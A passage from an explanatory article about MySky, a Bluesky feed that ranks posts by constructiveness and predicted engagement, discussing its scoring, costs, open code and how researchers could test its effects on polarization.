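When constructiveness and predicted engagement have equal weights, the score that varies more between posts still has more influence on their order. If nearly every post scored between 0.4 and 0.5 for constructiveness while engagement scores ran from 0.1 to 0.9, predicted engagement would determine most of the order even at the default setting. A user who wanted a noticeably more constructive feed would then have to move the slider a long way.

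The default matters because few people change settings, as Meta found when it let users hide the number of likes on posts. If MySky's users behave similarly, most will see the balance its designers chose. DiResta and Stray argue that every algorithm favours some values, so people should be able to see which ones and change them. They don't claim to have found the right values for a feed. Researchers at Princeton University are also studying what happens when users control their feeds, according to Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026).

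### Why an angry post can be constructive

Stray's post for AT Protocol describes constructive content as showing qualities such as reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect, or a genuine attempt to communicate across differences. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) adds that a post can express anger or strong disagreement and still qualify if the conflict helps people relate to each other across a difference rather than merely setting off another round of reactions.

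This is close to the distinction between constructive and destructive conflict that Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri took from peacebuilders. The same distinction underlies Mediators Foundation's *Better Conflict Bulletin*, a source of news and research that Stray directs.

For example, two people may be equally furious about a local clinic closing. One writes that their mother now travels two hours for dialysis, and asks supporters of the closure how she is supposed to manage. The other writes that everyone who voted for it wants poor people to die. Supporters can answer the question in the first post, but the second gives them a reason to retaliate.

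It is less certain that the software can make this distinction. The score rises with reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. A classifier for moral outrage may well flag both posts about the clinic. The first would then need enough of the rewarded qualities to offset the penalty, and a short, angry post about a real injustice might not have them. In the trial's version of this score, outrage alone lowered a post's score very little, but MySky's designers may have chosen different weights.

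The score will also have to change if it still depends on Perspective API, which Jigsaw plans to close on 31 December 2026. MySky's team is working on a scorer that would give a language model a post and a written instruction. A user could then ask for plenty of politics but less outrage. This would be more flexible than a slider, but the team would have to check that the model interpreted requests as users intended.

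### Users, costs and open code

MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by 28 August 2026. That is about nine times the number of people who received new feeds in the trial, and nobody is paying them to use it. Stray gave the same figure on 24 September but may have been repeating August's, so it doesn't show whether the audience was still growing.

Most independent feeds attract almost no attention. In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that the average custom feed had only two likes, while one of the most popular, a feed of science posts, had nearly 5,000. Likes undercount users, because people can save a feed without liking it, but MySky is clearly among the more successful feeds.

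MySky isn't the only large feed on Bluesky. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes For You, a feed that about 72,000 people use. Its creator runs it on a gaming PC in a living room, and it recommends posts that people with similar tastes have liked. A feed evidently doesn't need a constructiveness score to become popular on Bluesky, and some of MySky's users may come for its personalized recommendations and care little about the score.

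MySky costs more to run because its software collects, analyses and indexes every post on the network in real time. Stray puts the cost of running the full system at thousands of dollars a month. At $9,000 a month, for instance, that would be 15 cents for each daily user, not counting staff. This is little for a company but a lot for a hobbyist, so the project offers other developers two options:

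- **The code.** Anyone can copy the programs that collect posts, predict engagement and define the feed, then run the whole system.
- **The API.** Developers can send requests to MySky's servers and build their own feeds from the results, without having to process every post themselves.

In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites others who want to build a healthier platform to "steal our algorithm" rather than start from scratch. The project also promises to share data as far as privacy allows.

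Publishing the code could also help people game the feed. A campaigner could score several drafts of a post and publish the one that did best. Half of the score predicts engagement, which limits the reward for bland writing but may also favour a provocative post that uses just enough respectful language.

Stray lists open science among the project's aims and links to a post about measuring the effects of social media, but by October 2026 the project had apparently published no results on how MySky affects its users. The trial can't show these effects either, because even the ranker MySky most resembles, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, works differently. It ignored predicted engagement when it reordered the posts a platform had selected, whereas engagement makes up half of MySky's default score.

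### What a live feed can test

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of running experiments on social media, from surveys to tests run by the platforms. It rates each method high, medium or low on nine properties, such as realism and reproducibility. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the reasons behind them are useful for comparing MySky with the trial.

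Only two of the six established methods, a platform's own tests and outsiders' experiments on closed platforms, rate high for realism. A platform's own tests need the company's cooperation. Outsiders' experiments, for instance with specially created accounts, give researchers little control, and users often don't know they are taking part. Experiments on open platforms also rate high for realism, and researchers can run them without the company's approval. Browser extensions rate in the middle because they change what a person sees but not how the platform distributes posts.

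| | The trial's extension | A feed on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| **Phones** | No effect | Same feed on phones and computers |
| **Available posts** | Mostly those the platform had already selected | Any public post on the network |
| **Participants** | Recruited and paid | People who chose the feed, plus any whom researchers recruit |
| **Duration** | About three to five months | As long as someone maintains the feed |
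| **Effects on other people** | Hard to detect | Visible in public posts, likes and follows |

The first row matters because people who see the feed on every device should change more if the effect on polarization grows with exposure. If researchers kept surveying the same users of a long-running feed, they could also learn whether an effect fades as people get used to the feed.

The last row covers whether a calmer feed makes people write calmer posts, which the trial left open. Bluesky publishes a continuous stream of posts, likes, reposts and follows from the whole network. Researchers could compare what people wrote before and after joining MySky, then see whether their followers' posts changed too. The stream doesn't show how long someone looked at a post. To measure that, researchers would need to build their own version of the Bluesky app and persuade people to use it.

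Such an app takes a lot of work. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe a hypothetical test of warning labels on false claims, for which researchers would have to copy Bluesky's app, remove its branding, replace its crash-reporting and data-collection systems, and keep everything running throughout the study. The researchers would also hide participants' new posts from outsiders who haven't agreed to take part. This would protect outsiders, but in a study of MySky it would also prevent the effects on other people that make a live feed worth studying.

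### Users who select themselves

People who want a calmer feed are more likely to choose MySky, so comparing them with other Bluesky users would give only weak evidence of the feed's effect. They may have been less hostile before they joined. They may also have joined because they were tired of arguing, in which case their posts might have become calmer without it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning starting settings to new users who agree to take part. Half might begin with equal weights and half with constructiveness at zero. Researchers would then compare everyone by starting setting, including those who later moved the slider. If 30% of the first group turned constructiveness off and nobody in the second group turned it on, the measured difference would be about 70% of the feed's full effect.

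MySky has enough users for this only if many of them answer surveys. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 SD, the size found in the trial, would require about 21,500 respondents in each group, or 43,000 of MySky's roughly 60,000 daily users. Surveying people before as well as after the experiment would considerably reduce that number. But if only 5% of users took part, a single survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 SD or larger. Measuring the tone of public posts doesn't require a survey, though it leaves out people who read without posting.

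Users also influence each other. If people with the constructive setting write calmer posts and their friends in the other group read them, both groups become calmer and the difference shrinks. For this reason, Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate open platforms low on keeping groups separate. Assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same setting would help, but it would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

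The results of even a well-run experiment would apply only to the kind of people who choose MySky. The most hostile users may never try it, or may immediately turn constructiveness down. Ovadya's doubt about user choice also applies here, because a politician has little reason to change tone for a feed that only a small part of the audience uses.

### A one-sided network

Bluesky's American users lean left, and many joined after leaving X. A test there could show whether a constructive feed makes left-leaning people warmer towards Republicans, but it would have few Republicans to study and few posts by Republicans to show users. Stray and DiResta hope to bring MySky to other platforms to reach more diverse communities. This may be difficult because most large platforms don't let outsiders supply a feed.

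The lean also makes it harder to improve the score. MySky scores a post on how it is written, not on whether people who usually disagree would all value it, so a courteous post about why Republicans are wrong could score high and please only Democrats. The project's longer-term plan is to find points of friction within a community, then look for people or posts that appeal to the groups on either side. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that these divisions differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so one definition of good conversation won't suit all three.

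Bluesky's public likes could provide the data for a bridging-based feed. Researchers have already compiled *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky users' stances towards the main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. But a measure of approval across parties needs enough users from each, and on Bluesky a few hundred active conservatives might decide which posts counted as bridging. If the software instead inferred the groups from likes, it might find a divide within the left, such as between moderates and radicals. Bridging that divide could be useful to Bluesky's users, but it wouldn't necessarily make them less hostile to Republicans.
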